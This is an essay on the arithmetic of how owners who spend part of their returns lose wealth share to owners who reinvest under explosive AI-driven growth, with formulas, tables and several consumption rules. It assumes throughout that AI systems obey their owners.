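# How fast owners who consume lose ground to owners who reinvest under explosive growth

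## What it means to lose ground while growing richer

When two owners of capital earn the same return and only one of them spends any of it, the spender's share of their combined wealth falls, even though both grow richer. Suppose Anna and Bruno each own $100 million worth of companies, factories and data centres. Each has an AI system to manage the fortune, and the two systems are equally capable and obedient. Both fortunes earn 30 percent a year. Bruno reinvests everything he earns in productive capital, while Anna spends 5 percent of her wealth each year on things like houses, travel and medical treatment. After ten years of continuous compounding, Anna has about $1.2 billion and Bruno about $2 billion. Anna is twelve times as rich as she was, but her share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 percent to 38 percent.

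Anna and Bruno are principals, meaning that AI systems carry out their instructions and manage their wealth. A family, fund, firm or state can also be a principal. Anna is a consuming principal because she spends part of her return on things that produce no further wealth. Bruno is a reinvesting principal because he spends almost nothing this way. Some spending is hard to classify. A data centre is investment and a string quartet is consumption, but a laboratory that Anna funds out of curiosity might turn out to be either.

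A principal's wealth share is its wealth divided by everyone's combined wealth, and it can fall for decades while the principal's wealth multiplies. For two owners, it is often easier to use odds, which are one owner's wealth divided by the other's. Anna and Bruno start with equal wealth, so the odds are 1. After ten years, Anna has 61 cents for every dollar Bruno has, so the odds are 0.61.

If Anna cares about her health and her string quartet, she probably has little reason to mind losing ground. The blogger Zvi writes in *Dos Capital* that he would gladly accept a thousandfold rise in wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. A person's share of total wealth does matter for things that nobody can make more of, such as the world's most beautiful beach, which goes to the highest bidder. It also matters for power, since the rich can turn money into political influence,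 and Zvi accepts this as the good argument for caring about share.

Consumption rates and saving rates are easy to confuse. Anna's consumption rate is her yearly consumption as a fraction of her wealth, here 5 percent. Her saving rate is the fraction of her income, including capital gains, that she does not consume. She spends $5 of every $30 she earns, so her saving rate is 83 percent. The saving rate depends on both the consumption rate and the return, which is what a unit of capital earns in a year after depreciation (the loss of value as machines wear out or go out of date). If the return were 5 percent and Anna still consumed 5 percent of her wealth, her saving rate would be zero and her fortune would never grow. If the return were 100 percent, the same consumption rate would give her a saving rate of 95 percent. We therefore can't infer much about the consumption rate of the rich from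 the fact that they save most of their income, unless we also know their return.

A return of 30 percent across a whole economy is far outside experience. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year in recent decades, doubling about every 23 years. Explosive growth means growth of 10 to 100 percent a year. Output doubles in seven years at the low end and in a little over eight months at the high end. Economists disagree about whether an economy could grow that fast and whether owners would earn correspondingly high returns.

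### Why wages used to hold the process back

The worry that inequality compounds is older than AI. In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to rise through the generations, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, until a war or a wasteful heir interrupts the rise. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

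They doubt him about the past because capital has needed workers. Suppose an owner saves more and buys more machines. While people have only two hands, a third hammer is less useful than the first two, so each new machine adds less to output than the one before. Owners can earn on each machine roughly what the last one adds, so the return falls for every owner. Workers gain, because an hour of work is worth more when there is plenty of equipment to use. If capital is close to useless without labour, the return falls by a larger proportion than the stock of capital rises, and owners as a group end up with less income than before. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of oases in a desert. One owner who digs a new well gets richer, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, they earn less even though they have far more water to sell.

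Economists call two inputs with this relation gross complements. The evidence that capital and labour have been gross complements is fairly strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result robust at least for the United States. It also fits the fact that capital's share of income in rich countries has long stayed mostly between 20 and 40 percent, with the rest going to wages.

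The correction helped someone like Anna only indirectly. A lower return slows the growth of her wealth and Bruno's equally, so if she keeps spending 5 percent of her wealth, it still grows 5 points a year more slowly than his. But the correction did limit the share of total income an owner like Bruno could ever receive, since most income went to people for their work. Wages also allowed people without wealth to become owners. Even if Anna's children inherited nothing, they could take jobs, save, and become owners themselves. Poor countries could do something similar by importing machines for workers who had few of them, and for about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest.

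### What changes under full automation

Full automation means that machines can replace labour in producing almost everything, so capital can grow without more workers. Trammell and Patel add that capital must be abundant, because robots that could be built but haven't been change little. In a separate post on wages, Trammell adds that the inputs machines need to produce a unit of output, such as electricity, must cost less than people now earn for producing it. People may still work under full automation, and their wages may even be high.

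A formula in the same post shows how high wages and a vanishing labour share can go together. Let K be capital and L labour, and let A and B stand for the technology that makes each of them more productive. Output is

Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

With no workers at all, output is simply AK, so doubling the machines doubles it. With workers, each extra machine adds more than A, however many machines there are already. The return therefore has a floor, which it lacked when capital was close to useless without labour. Assume that each unit of labour and capital is paid what the last unit adds to output. If AK and BL both equal 1, output is 4, and workers and owners each get 2. If capital then grows a hundredfold while the workforce stays the same, output rises to 121. Total wages rise from 2 to 11, so every worker earns five and a half times as much, but labour's share of income falls from 50 percent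 to 9. Another hundredfold increase in capital reduces it to about 1 percent. Like Anna, the workers become richer in absolute terms but poorer relative to others.

Capital and labour have become gross substitutes in this example, so the old correction no longer works. Bruno can keep adding machines without driving the return towards zero, and wages are too small a share of income to create many new owners. In the past, heirs and foundations broke up many large fortunes by spending them, and the money often went to people who were already working and saving. Trammell and Patel expect that after full automation, neither a person who spent a fortune nor their heirs could earn it back. They also expect owners to foresee this and tie up wealth in trusts that forbid their descendants to spend it quickly.

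This leads to their main thesis that, without strong redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were richest when capital took over from labour, or to their heirs, and within that group to those who save most and invest for the highest long-run return. Willingness to take risks and the ability to stick to a saving plan also matter. An owner who is too cautious builds wealth slowly, and one who is too bold goes bust. Having many children does not help, although some writers have expected the future to belong to large families.

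The thesis depends on owners being different. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the case in which everyone has an equally good AI adviser and so earns the same return. Each fortune then grows at the same rate, and the distribution of wealth stays about where it was when the boom began. This is right if everyone also spends the same fraction of their wealth. Trammell and Patel write that with equal tax rates, saving rates and returns, and no shocks to anyone's wealth, income inequality would settle at a very high level and stay there. They suggest a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same income and 1 that one person has all of it. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Inequality would keep rising from there only if owners differed in some persistent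 way. For instance, large investors may get into the best companies before small ones can. A difference in saving is enough by itself, and it is the only difference between Anna and Bruno.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that easier substitution would lift capital's share of income from 30 percent to 60 or 70, but he objects to the further step to 100 percent. That would require machines, he argues, either to be perfect substitutes for people in every task or to accumulate without limit. Unlimited accumulation requires returns to stay permanently above what savers demand, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year after depreciation, however much capital there is, which he considers an extreme assumption. He may well be right about the end point, but Anna can lose most of her share long before it. If capital takes 70 percent of income and returns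 are high, she falls behind Bruno as fast as she would at 100 percent, although new owners who save out of wages would then dilute both of them. His objection matters more if accumulation stops early, because returns would then fall back to ordinary levels and explosive growth would be over.

Another doubt is about what rich people will want to buy. In a June 2026 conversation that Patel hosted, the economist Alex Imas argued that people may go on paying for services because a human provides them, such as a doctor telling a patient the diagnosis. Machines cannot make such services plentiful, so wages could remain a large part of income. Owners who had enough of everything that machines produce would also have less reason to keep investing. Trammell replied that someone who never has enough capital will save more than someone who does, and will eventually hold most of the wealth. The economy's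 labour share then depends on what that person buys, which is mostly machines. If he is right, Anna's spending on a string quartet can help keep musicians in well-paid work only while people like her own a good part of the world's wealth. Imas conceded that a few such accumulators might be enough for this to happen, but doubted that many people are like that.

### Why obedient AI leaves the question open

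All of this assumes that AI systems do as their owners say. Zvi agrees that the thesis follows from basic mathematics if humans keep control of their AI systems, keep owning most of the capital, and can rely on property rights at any scale, but finds it hard to believe that all three conditions would hold. The argument here supposes that they do.

The labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued are separate. In Anna's case, AI systems do the labour, her wishes direct it, and she values a comfortable life with music in it. A technical solution to the problem of AI obedience would ensure that her systems do what she wants. They would then work as hard for her as Bruno's do for him, and neither owner would be held back by the limits of human thinking. Bruno would still pull ahead, because he wants his money used to make more money. Anna could do the same for fifty years without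 losing ground, then enjoy her wealth afterwards. She falls behind to the extent that she wants some of the good things now.

The thesis does not settle how fast she falls behind. Trammell and Patel say what happens eventually, and they make no claim about how long growth would last. There are three candidate answers to the question of speed.

The loss could take generations. Anna would notice little in her own lifetime, if lifetimes stay about as long as they are now, but her grandchildren would find that the family had become a minor owner. This is the natural expectation if her spending stays at a few percent of her wealth however fast the economy grows, though growth might well stop before the family had lost much of its share.

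On another view, losing ground takes years. Anna might get used to spending a fixed share of her returns, so her consumption would rise with them. The faster the economy grew, the faster she would fall behind Bruno, and she could go from his equal to a small shareholder in the time it takes a child to finish school.

On the shortest estimate, owners who consume lose ground within months. In an example from *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year and invested money grows about a thousandfold annually. Someone who invests half of the first year's payment has $25 million at the start of the second year, while friends who spent all of theirs have only the next $50,000. A thousandfold return is far above even the top of the range for explosive growth, and the friends are much less careful than Anna because they save nothing.

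## The arithmetic of a constant growth gap

In *Machine intelligence and capital*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches much the same conclusion as Trammell and Patel, also without dates. In his simple model, owners who reinvest less hold a gradually shrinking share of wealth, until very patient owners hold nearly everything. He thinks the model fits today's world badly but expects it to fit much better with machine intelligence.

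"Gradually" could mean ten years or a thousand. How long the shift takes depends only on the starting and final shares and the growth gap, which is the reinvesting principal's growth rate minus the consuming principal's.

### Why the odds fall in a straight line

Let Anna start with wealth A₀ and grow at rate a, and let Bruno start with B₀ and grow at rate b. If both rates are constant and compound continuously, then after t years they have

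A = A₀e^(at) and B = B₀e^(bt)

Divide Anna's wealth by Bruno's to get the odds, and write g for the growth gap b − a:

A/B = (A₀/B₀)e^(−gt)

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

ln(A/B) = ln(A₀/B₀) − gt

The logarithm of the odds therefore falls by g every year, so its graph over time is a straight line. Anna's fortune grows at 25 percent and Bruno's at 30, so g is 0.05. After ten years the logarithm has fallen from 0 to −0.5, and e^(−0.5) is 0.61, so Anna has 61 cents for every dollar of Bruno's.

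The 30 percent return cancels out of the calculation. If Bruno's fortune grew at 8 percent and Anna's at 3, she would lose share exactly as fast. A crash that halves both fortunes does not change the odds. If the gap varies from year to year, the formula still works with the average gap over the period.

Anna's share, x, falls at a rate of g × x(1 − x) a year, so it doesn't fall in a straight line, even though the logarithm of her odds does. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives this equation for the capital of two kinds of trader. With a gap of 5 percent, Anna loses 1.25 percentage points a year when she owns half, 0.45 points when she owns a tenth, and 0.05 points when she owns a hundredth. In the market the paper then studies, the gap shrinks as the more successful kind of trader becomes more common. If the gap reaches zero before that kind owns everything,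 both survive with stable shares. Anna could similarly keep a stable share if Bruno began to spend more as he got richer.

Epidemiologists use the same straight line to follow variants of a virus. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* (Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues, 2022) explains that when an old strain and a new variant both spread exponentially, the log odds of the new variant rise at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rates. Researchers can estimate that difference by fitting a line to the data. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* (Gill, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a variant with an advantage of 0.1 per day, which goes from 10 to 90 percent of cases in 44 days. With a gap of 0.05 per year, Bruno would need 88 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the wealth.

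The virus data also give a reason not to assume that a growth gap is constant. Estimates of the Alpha variant's transmission advantage in the United Kingdom fell from 89 percent to 54 percent between December and mid-January. Blanquart and colleagues show that a variant that infects a fixed percentage more people per case outgrows its rivals by a wider margin when the whole epidemic is growing faster. The growth gap between owners who consume and owners who reinvest could also widen in a boom, depending on how owners decide what to spend.

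### How long a fall takes

Rearranging the equation gives the time T that a fall takes:

T = ln(starting odds / final odds) / g

A fall from 50 to 10 percent changes the odds from 1 to 1/9. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20, so the fall takes 2.20/g years. A fall from 50 to 1 percent brings the odds to 1/99 and takes 4.60/g years. The times in the table and the worked examples in the rest of the section are original calculations from this formula, unless a source is given. The last column is for a small group of reinvestors who start with a thousandth of all wealth.

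| Growth gap per year (continuous) | Consumer falls from 50 to 10 percent | Consumer falls from 50 to 1 percent | Reinvestors rise from 0.1 to 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 220 years | 460 years | 691 years |
| 3 percent | 73 years | 153 years | 230 years |
| 10 percent | 22 years | 46 years | 69 years |
| 30 percent | 7.3 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| 100 percent | 2.2 years | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |

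With a gap of 5 percent, Anna's share of the combined wealth would fall to a tenth after 44 years and to a hundredth after 92. Gaps in ordinary financial markets are often much smaller. Hongjun Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) uses calibrations to estimate how quickly investors with mistaken beliefs lose wealth to others, and finds that the process is extremely slow. This fits the first row, where a gap of 1 percent takes more than two centuries to reduce an owner's share from half to a tenth.

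The time a given fall takes is inversely proportional to the growth gap, so a gap ten times as wide makes the fall ten times as fast. Trammell and Patel give an example with the same property, in which an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its taxes, the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5 percent, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after around a decade. At 100 percent, this takes at most a year. The low-tax country pulls away faster than a constant gap of 5 or 100 percent would imply, because the investor also moves earnings there from the high-tax country.

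Returns are uncertain, and random variation can obscure a small gap for a long time. Suppose Anna's returns differ from Bruno's at random, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points a year. After nine years, the typical effect of luck on the log odds is 0.45, as large as the effect of her spending. After a century, the typical effect of luck is 1.5 and the effect of spending is 5. Spending eventually matters more because its effect grows in proportion to time, while the effect of independent good and bad years grows only with the square root of time.

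In one economic version of this argument, people's patience determines how much they consume. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives an example in which each trader consumes a fixed fraction of wealth every period and bets the rest on what will happen next. Less patient traders consume a larger fraction. If one trader consumes 5 percent a year and another 1 percent, and both forecast equally well, the first trader's share of their combined wealth falls from 50 to 10 percent in about 53 years. Traders also lose wealth when they forecast badly, so a patient trader with wrong beliefs can lose ground to an impatient one with right beliefs.

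Blume and Easley prove that the less patient of two equally good forecasters eventually consumes almost nothing, but they assume that the economy's total goods stay within fixed bounds. They warn that the result may fail if the total grows too quickly, as it would under explosive growth. The formula for the odds still holds, because it takes growth rates as given, whatever led people to choose them. But impatience may then be a poor predictor of whose wealth grows slowest. In Yan's model, an investor's survival depends on risk aversion as well as patience and accurate beliefs.

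### Annual rates and continuous rates

In ordinary speech, a fortune that grows by 100 percent a year doubles in a year. The table uses continuous rates, which compound at every moment, so a rate of 100 percent multiplies a fortune by e, or about 2.72, in a year. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the annual rate, so annual growth of 100 percent is a continuous rate of ln 2, or 0.693.

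The difference between annual and continuous growth rates matters when growth is fast. If Bruno's fortune doubles every year and Anna consumes everything she earns, so that hers stays constant, the gap between their continuous rates is 0.693. Her share of their combined wealth falls from 50 to 10 percent in 3.2 years, about a year longer than one would expect from the bottom row of the table. At 10 percent annual growth, the continuous rate is 9.5 percent, and the same fall takes 23 years instead of 22.

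Subtracting one annual growth rate from another can also mislead. If one fortune grows by 5 percent a year and another not at all, the slower owner's share of their combined wealth falls from 50 to 10 percent in 45 years. If the rates are 100 and 95 percent, the gap is still five points, but the same fall takes 87 years. The time depends on the ratio of the two annual growth factors, and 2 to 1.95 is closer to equality than 1.05 to 1. Converting each annual rate to a continuously compounded rate before subtracting avoids the error.

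### A small minority of reinvestors

Pure reinvestors may well be rare, so the two groups may not start with equal fortunes. Suppose reinvestors own 0.1 percent of all wealth when the boom begins, and all other owners consume at the same rate as one another. The ratio of the reinvestors' wealth to everyone else's starts at 1/999 and grows at the rate g, the growth gap, so they own half of all wealth after ln(999)/g, or about 6.9/g, years. If the gap is 5 percent a year, that takes 138 years.

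With a gap of 30 percent, the reinvestors take 23 years to go from 0.1 percent of the world's wealth to half, and their share stays small for most of that time. They need nearly eight years to reach 1 percent and another eight to reach 10 percent. At that point the consumers as a group still own 90 percent and might reasonably conclude that the worry was overblown. But even though the reinvestors' behaviour doesn't change, the consumers' share falls to half seven years later and to a tenth seven years after that.

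Starting small delays the reinvestors surprisingly little. If they began with one millionth of all wealth instead of one thousandth, they would need 13.8/g years to reach half, which is only twice as long. Halving the gap g would delay them just as much. A forecast of when the reinvestors take over is therefore much more sensitive to an error in the gap than to a similar proportional error in their current share.

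### More than two owners

With many principals, each has a growth rate of its own, and total wealth grows at the average of these rates, weighted by how much wealth each principal has. Each principal's share therefore grows at the principal's own rate minus that average. If xᵢ is the share of principal i, gᵢ its growth rate and ḡ the weighted average, the share changes each year by

xᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

Biologists call this the replicator equation. Argasinski and Broom (2012) derive it the same way in *Ecological theatre and the evolutionary game* for animals with different strategies, where the growth rates come from births and deaths instead of investment returns.

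An owner's share can rise before it falls if her fortune at first grows faster than the weighted average. Add a third owner, Carlos, who earns the same 30 percent as Anna and Bruno but spends 20 percent of his wealth every year, so his fortune grows at 10 percent. If all three start with a third of the wealth, the average growth rate is 21.7 percent. Anna's fortune grows at 25 percent, so her share rises to about 36 percent over the first five and a half years. But as Carlos's share shrinks, the average rises towards Bruno's 30 percent. Anna is back at a third after twelve years and down to 18 percent after thirty. She reaches 10 percent after 44 years, the same as she would without Carlos, because by then he owns only about a hundredth of a percent of the wealth.

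Her odds against Bruno fell in a straight line the whole time. Similarly, Gill and colleagues measure each virus variant against a single reference variant, because its advantage over all the others together would appear to change whenever the others did. Someone in Anna's position who looks only at her share of world wealth could see it rise for years at the expense of bigger spenders and miss that she is steadily losing ground to the owners who will eventually matter most.

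### What it would take to lose ground in months

For a consuming owner's share to fall from 50 to 10 percent in six months, the growth gap would have to be 2.20 divided by 0.5, or about 4.4 a year. If the consumer's fortune stood still, the reinvestor's would have to double roughly every eight weeks and grow 81-fold in a year. Returns of 10 to 100 percent a year are far too low for this. Even at a continuous 100 percent, an owner who consumes all of the return but none of the capital takes 2.2 years to fall that far.

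In the earlier example, displacement can happen within months only because money is assumed to grow a thousandfold in a year. At that rate, which is 6.9 per year compounded continuously, an owner whose wealth stood still would see their share fall from 50 to 10 percent in just under four months.

A smaller loss can happen within months. At the top of the range, the share of an owner who saves nothing drops from 50 percent to 38 percent in half a year, a fall that took Anna ten years. To reach 10 percent in six months with returns of 100 percent, the owner would have to spend at a rate of 4.4 times her wealth a year, which would eat into her capital and leave her with only 18 percent of her original fortune. The fall could also be faster if larger fortunes earned higher returns, but the gap would then widen as the richer owner pulled ahead instead of staying constant.

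## How the consumption rule sets the speed

A boom speeds up Anna's loss of share only if it makes her spend a larger fraction of her wealth. Since she and Bruno earn the same return, r, the gap between their growth rates equals her consumption rate. The earlier examples held that rate at 5 percent whatever the return, but a real owner might change it in a boom.

Anna and Bruno again start with $100 million each, and Bruno reinvests everything. The table shows how long Anna's share of their combined wealth takes to fall from 50 to 10 percent under several spending rules, or where her share settles if it never falls that far. Under each of the first four rules, she starts by spending $4 million a year if the return is 10 percent. The last two rules assume she plans her spending to get the most enjoyment from it over time. Curvature measures how quickly an extra dollar of spending loses its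 value to her as she spends more. The figures are original calculations from the formulas in this section.

| How Anna spends | Return of 10 percent | Return of 30 percent | Return of 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent of her wealth | 55 years | 55 years | 55 years |
| 40 percent of her income | 55 years | 18 years | 5.5 years |
| A fixed $4 million a year | Settles at 37.5 percent | Settles at 46 percent | Settles at 49 percent |
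| $4 million at first, then rising with the square root of her wealth | Settles at 26 percent | Settles at 43 percent | Settles at 48 percent |
| Best plan with impatience of 2 percent and curvature of 1 | 110 years | 110 years | 110 years |
| Best plan with impatience of 2 percent and curvature of 2 | 37 years | 14 years | 4.3 years |

Faster growth hurts Anna under two of these rules, makes no difference under two, and protects her under the other two. The choice of rule also matters more when growth is faster. Among the rules that bring her down to a tenth, the slowest takes three times as long as the fastest at a return of 10 percent, and about 25 times as long at 100 percent.

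### A fraction of wealth or a fraction of income

If Anna spends 4 percent of her wealth each year, the gap is 4 percent whatever the return, as before, and her share falls to a tenth after 2.20/0.04 = 55 years. At a return of 100 percent, 55 years of growth would multiply Bruno's fortune by more than 10²³, so growth would surely have stopped before her share fell that far.

American law imposes a rule of this kind on charitable foundations, which must normally spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel expect this minimum to become close to meaningless under full automation, because returns will be many times higher than 5 percent and foundations can largely get around the rule. The minimum would indeed hardly slow a foundation's own growth, but a foundation that actually spent 5 percent would still lose share to an owner who reinvests everything, at the same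 speed as today.

Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring individuals to spend at a minimum rate, to stop the most determined savers from outgrowing everyone else. Under the gap formula, if Bruno had to consume 3 percent of his wealth while Anna consumed 4, the gap would be 1 point, and her fall to a tenth would take 220 years instead of 55. Trammell and Patel note that someone like Bruno might try to comply by "spending" on something close to investment, such as research. The gap would then widen again to the extent that the research earned him a return.

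Suppose instead that Anna spends 40 percent of her returns. Her consumption rate and the gap are then both 0.4r. At a return of 10 percent, she spends $4 million in the first year, the same as before. At 100 percent, she spends at a rate of $40 million a year from the start, and her share falls to a tenth in five and a half years. Under this rule, the gap grows in proportion to the return, so she loses ground faster when growth is faster.

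Economists often build income-based rules into their models. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models households that spend a large part of their wages, a small part of their capital income, and a little of their wealth. Under a rule like this, an owner without wages faces a gap with one part that rises with the return and another that stays fixed. For illustration, if she spent a tenth of her income plus 1 percent of her wealth, the gap would be 2 percent at a return of 10 percent and 11 percent at a return of 100 percent. Wossnig adopted the rule partly because it keeps the simulated economy stable, after output blew up in an earlier version. That is a good reason to use it in a simulation of taxes, but it is weak evidence of how owners would behave at returns nobody has experienced.

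### A fixed amount

Anna might instead want a particular life, which costs $4 million a year however rich she becomes. Measure wealth in units of her starting fortune, so that she begins with 1 and spends c₀ = 0.04 a year. Her wealth A then changes at the rate

dA/dt = rA − c₀

The solution is

A = c₀/r + (1 − c₀/r)e^(rt)

Bruno has e^(rt), so dividing by his wealth gives the odds:

A/B = 1 − (c₀/r)(1 − e^(−rt))

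The last term shrinks toward zero over time, so the odds approach 1 − c₀/r. With a 10 percent return, the limit is 0.6, which gives her a share of 37.5 percent. With a 100 percent return, it is 0.96, which gives her about 49 percent.

A fund of c₀/r would pay for Anna's way of life forever. At a return of 10 percent, a fund of $40 million yields $4 million a year without shrinking. It is as if Anna put $40 million into such a fund on the first day and left the other $60 million to compound exactly as Bruno's money does. The fund becomes a negligible part of her fortune as the rest grows, so she ends up with 60 cents for every dollar of Bruno's. At a higher return she needs a smaller fund, and at 100 percent she needs only $4 million.

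Most of the loss comes early, with half of it in the first 0.69/r years. That is about seven years at a return of 10 percent and eight months at 100 percent. Someone who projected Anna's early losses forward would therefore greatly overestimate her final loss.

Spending a fixed amount each year is much riskier at today's returns. If the return were 3 percent and Anna spent $4 million every year, she would run out of money after 46 years. The same habit is nearly harmless in a boom, though people used to ordinary returns may find that hard to believe.

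If her costs instead grow at a steady rate s, she needs a fund of c₀/(r − s) rather than c₀/r, so her safety depends on how far the return exceeds the growth of her spending. With costs rising by 5 percent a year and a return of 10 percent, she needs to set aside $80 million, and her share settles at 17 percent instead of 37.5. At a return of 30 percent, the same rise in costs barely lowers her share, which settles at 46 percent. If she has less than the fund requires, she eventually goes broke.

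### Spending that lags behind wealth

Most people who become much richer do spend more, though perhaps not in proportion. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, gives owners of capital a consumption function with this property:

c = κW^φ

Here c is yearly consumption, W is wealth, κ is a constant that sets the level, and the exponent φ lies between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, an owner who becomes a hundred times richer spends ten times as much, so her consumption rate falls to a tenth of what it was. Caballero, following earlier work by the economist Ludwig Straub, uses the function to explain how AI could raise saving. As AI shifts income towards owners and makes them richer, they save a larger fraction of their income, which makes it cheaper to finance more capital.

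For an owner in Anna's position, wealth changes at the rate

dW/dt = rW − κW^φ

This looks harder than the equation for fixed spending, but a substitution turns one into the other. Define u = W^(1−φ). Then

du/dt = (1 − φ)(ru − κ)

If she starts with W = 1, then κ is her initial spending c₀. Solving for u, converting back to W and dividing by Bruno's e^(rt) gives the odds:

A/B = [1 − (c₀/r)(1 − e^(−(1−φ)rt))]^(1/(1−φ))

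The exponential again dies away, and the odds settle at

(1 − c₀/r)^(1/(1−φ))

This holds as long as she starts out spending less than her whole return. With φ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the final odds are the square of the odds under fixed spending. They are 0.36 (a 26 percent share) at a return of 10 percent, 0.75 (43 percent) at 30 percent, and 0.92 (48 percent) at 100 percent.

The formula connects two of the earlier rules. With φ = 0, Anna's spending is a fixed amount, and as φ approaches 1, it approaches a fixed fraction of her wealth, which gives final odds of zero. When φ is close to 1, the outcome depends heavily on the return. With φ = 0.9 and a return of 10 percent, her share falls to a tenth after 68 years, not much later than under proportional spending, and eventually settles below 1 percent. But it settles at 19 percent if the return is 30 percent, and at 40 percent if the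 return is 100 percent. Even a slight tendency for spending to lag behind wealth can preserve most of an owner's share if the boom is fast enough and lasts long enough.

The parameters of Caballero's numerical example imply a φ far below 0.9, about 0.18 in the poorer of the model's two stable economies and 0.06 in the richer one. He derives the function from the preferences of an owner who enjoys wealth for its own sake, but it matches that owner's best choice exactly at only one level of wealth, because the true exponent falls as wealth rises. With a constant φ of 0.18 and a return of 10 percent, Anna's share would settle at 35 percent, close to the result for fixed spending. But Caballero chose those parameters to illustrate a mechanism, so they are weak evidence about real owners.

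### What a planner would choose

These rules don't explain why Anna would choose them. Economists usually assume that she gets some satisfaction, or utility, from spending at each date and chooses the plan with the highest total. Two numbers describe her preferences. Her impatience, ρ, is the rate at which she discounts future utility. Her curvature, θ, determines how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as she spends more. When she spends c a year, an extra dollar is worth c^(−θ) to her. Doubling her spending therefore halves the value of an extra dollar if θ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2.

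If her plan is the best available, she cannot gain by moving a dollar of spending from one date to another. A dollar she saves grows at rate r, while impatience reduces the value of what it will buy at rate ρ. The value of an extra dollar of spending must therefore fall at the rate r − ρ, or she would do better by saving more or less. That value falls θ times as fast as her spending grows, so her spending has to grow at

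(r − ρ)/θ

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, prove that households with these preferences consume a constant fraction of their wealth, if one counts the value of their future wages as part of it. An owner with no wages therefore has wealth that grows at the same rate as her spending. Bruno's wealth grows at r, so the gap is

r − (r − ρ)/θ = (ρ + (θ − 1)r)/θ

With θ = 1, the gap equals the impatience rate ρ, whatever the return. If ρ is 2 percent, Anna's share takes 110 years to fall to a tenth, however fast the economy grows. With θ = 2 and the same ρ, the gap rises with the return, from 6 percent at a return of 10 percent to 16 percent at 30 percent and 51 percent at 100 percent.

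Curvature has this effect because a higher return gives Anna both a reason to save and a reason to spend now. Each dollar she saves will buy more later, but she will also be much richer then and need the extra dollars less. Ignoring impatience, suppose that a dollar saved today becomes ten dollars, and that by then Anna will be spending ten times as much as she does today. With θ = 1, each of the ten future dollars is worth a tenth as much to her as a dollar today, so saving one more dollar leaves her neither better nor worse off. With θ = 2, each future dollar is worth a hundredth as much, so all ten together are worth only a tenth of the dollar she gave up, and she would rather spend it now.

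If θ is below 1, the reason to save is stronger. With θ = 0.9 and impatience of 2 percent, the gap at a return of 10 percent is only 1.1 percent. At returns above 20 percent, the formula gives a negative consumption rate, which makes no sense for an owner who starts with only her wealth. The result Moll and colleagues prove does not apply there, because it requires the return to exceed the growth rate of wealth. An owner with these preferences has no best plan, because she could always do better by putting off more spending, and in practice she would probably behave much like Bruno.

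These results compare Anna with Bruno, who never consumes anything. No planner of this kind would do that, so Bruno is more like a company that never pays a dividend or a trust that forbids spending. If two planners differ only in patience, a boom does not widen the gap between their growth rates. Suppose both have a curvature of 2, but one has an impatience of 4 percent and the other 1 percent. Their fortunes grow at (r − 0.04)/2 and (r − 0.01)/2, so the gap is 1.5 percentage points at any return r, and the less patient owner takes 146 years to fall from half of their combined wealth to a tenth.

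A higher return magnifies a difference in curvature. If both owners have an impatience of 2 percent but one has a curvature of 2 and the other 1.5, the fall takes 165 years at a return of 10 percent, 47 years at 30 percent and 13 years at 100 percent. In these standard preferences, curvature also measures risk aversion, which is partly why risk aversion helps determine who survives in Yan's model, even among investors who forecast equally well.

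Fear of losing a fortune has an effect similar to impatience. In the model that Moll and colleagues use, each household faces a constant yearly chance of losing everything it owns. This could represent a family member who stops caring about the heirs and spends everything, or new technology that makes the family's investment worthless. A household that knows about this risk discounts the future at its own impatience plus the yearly chance of ruin. If Anna's own impatience is 2 percent and she thinks the chance of ruin is also 2 percent, she plans as if her impatience were 4 percent. With a curvature of 1, this halves the time her share takes to fall to a tenth, from 110 years to 55, even if the ruin never comes. The trusts that Trammell and Patel expect owners to set up could therefore stop an heir from squandering the money and also give the present owner less reason to spend it first.

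An heir who spends half the fortune at once halves the odds, which is the same effect as spending 4 percent a year for 17 years. This is true at any return.

The planner's choice helps judge the rule of spending a fixed fraction of income. Piketty assumed that whole countries follow a similar rule, saving a constant share of national income after replacing worn-out capital. *Is Piketty's Second Law of Capitalism Fundamental?* finds that this assumption fits American data poorly, while standard growth theory and the theory of optimal saving fit reasonably well. In both theories, the share saved falls to zero as growth does.

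But the assumption of a constant saving rate fails mainly because it implies high saving when growth is slow, and it is more accurate when growth is fast. A planner with a curvature of 2 and an impatience of 2 percent saves nothing at a return of 2 percent. She saves 40 percent of her income at a return of 10 percent, 47 percent at 30 percent and 49 percent at 100 percent. At returns above 10 percent, she spends about half her income. So the evidence against a constant saving rate in ordinary times does not rule it out under explosive growth, and a curvature above 1 would give an owner a reason to adopt it.

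We would therefore like to know the true curvature, but AI models don't settle it. The owners in Caballero's model and the households in the saving model discussed next both have a curvature of 1 for consumption. This value is common, but it is also the only one at which a higher return leaves the planner's consumption rate unchanged.

### Saving in a race for AI

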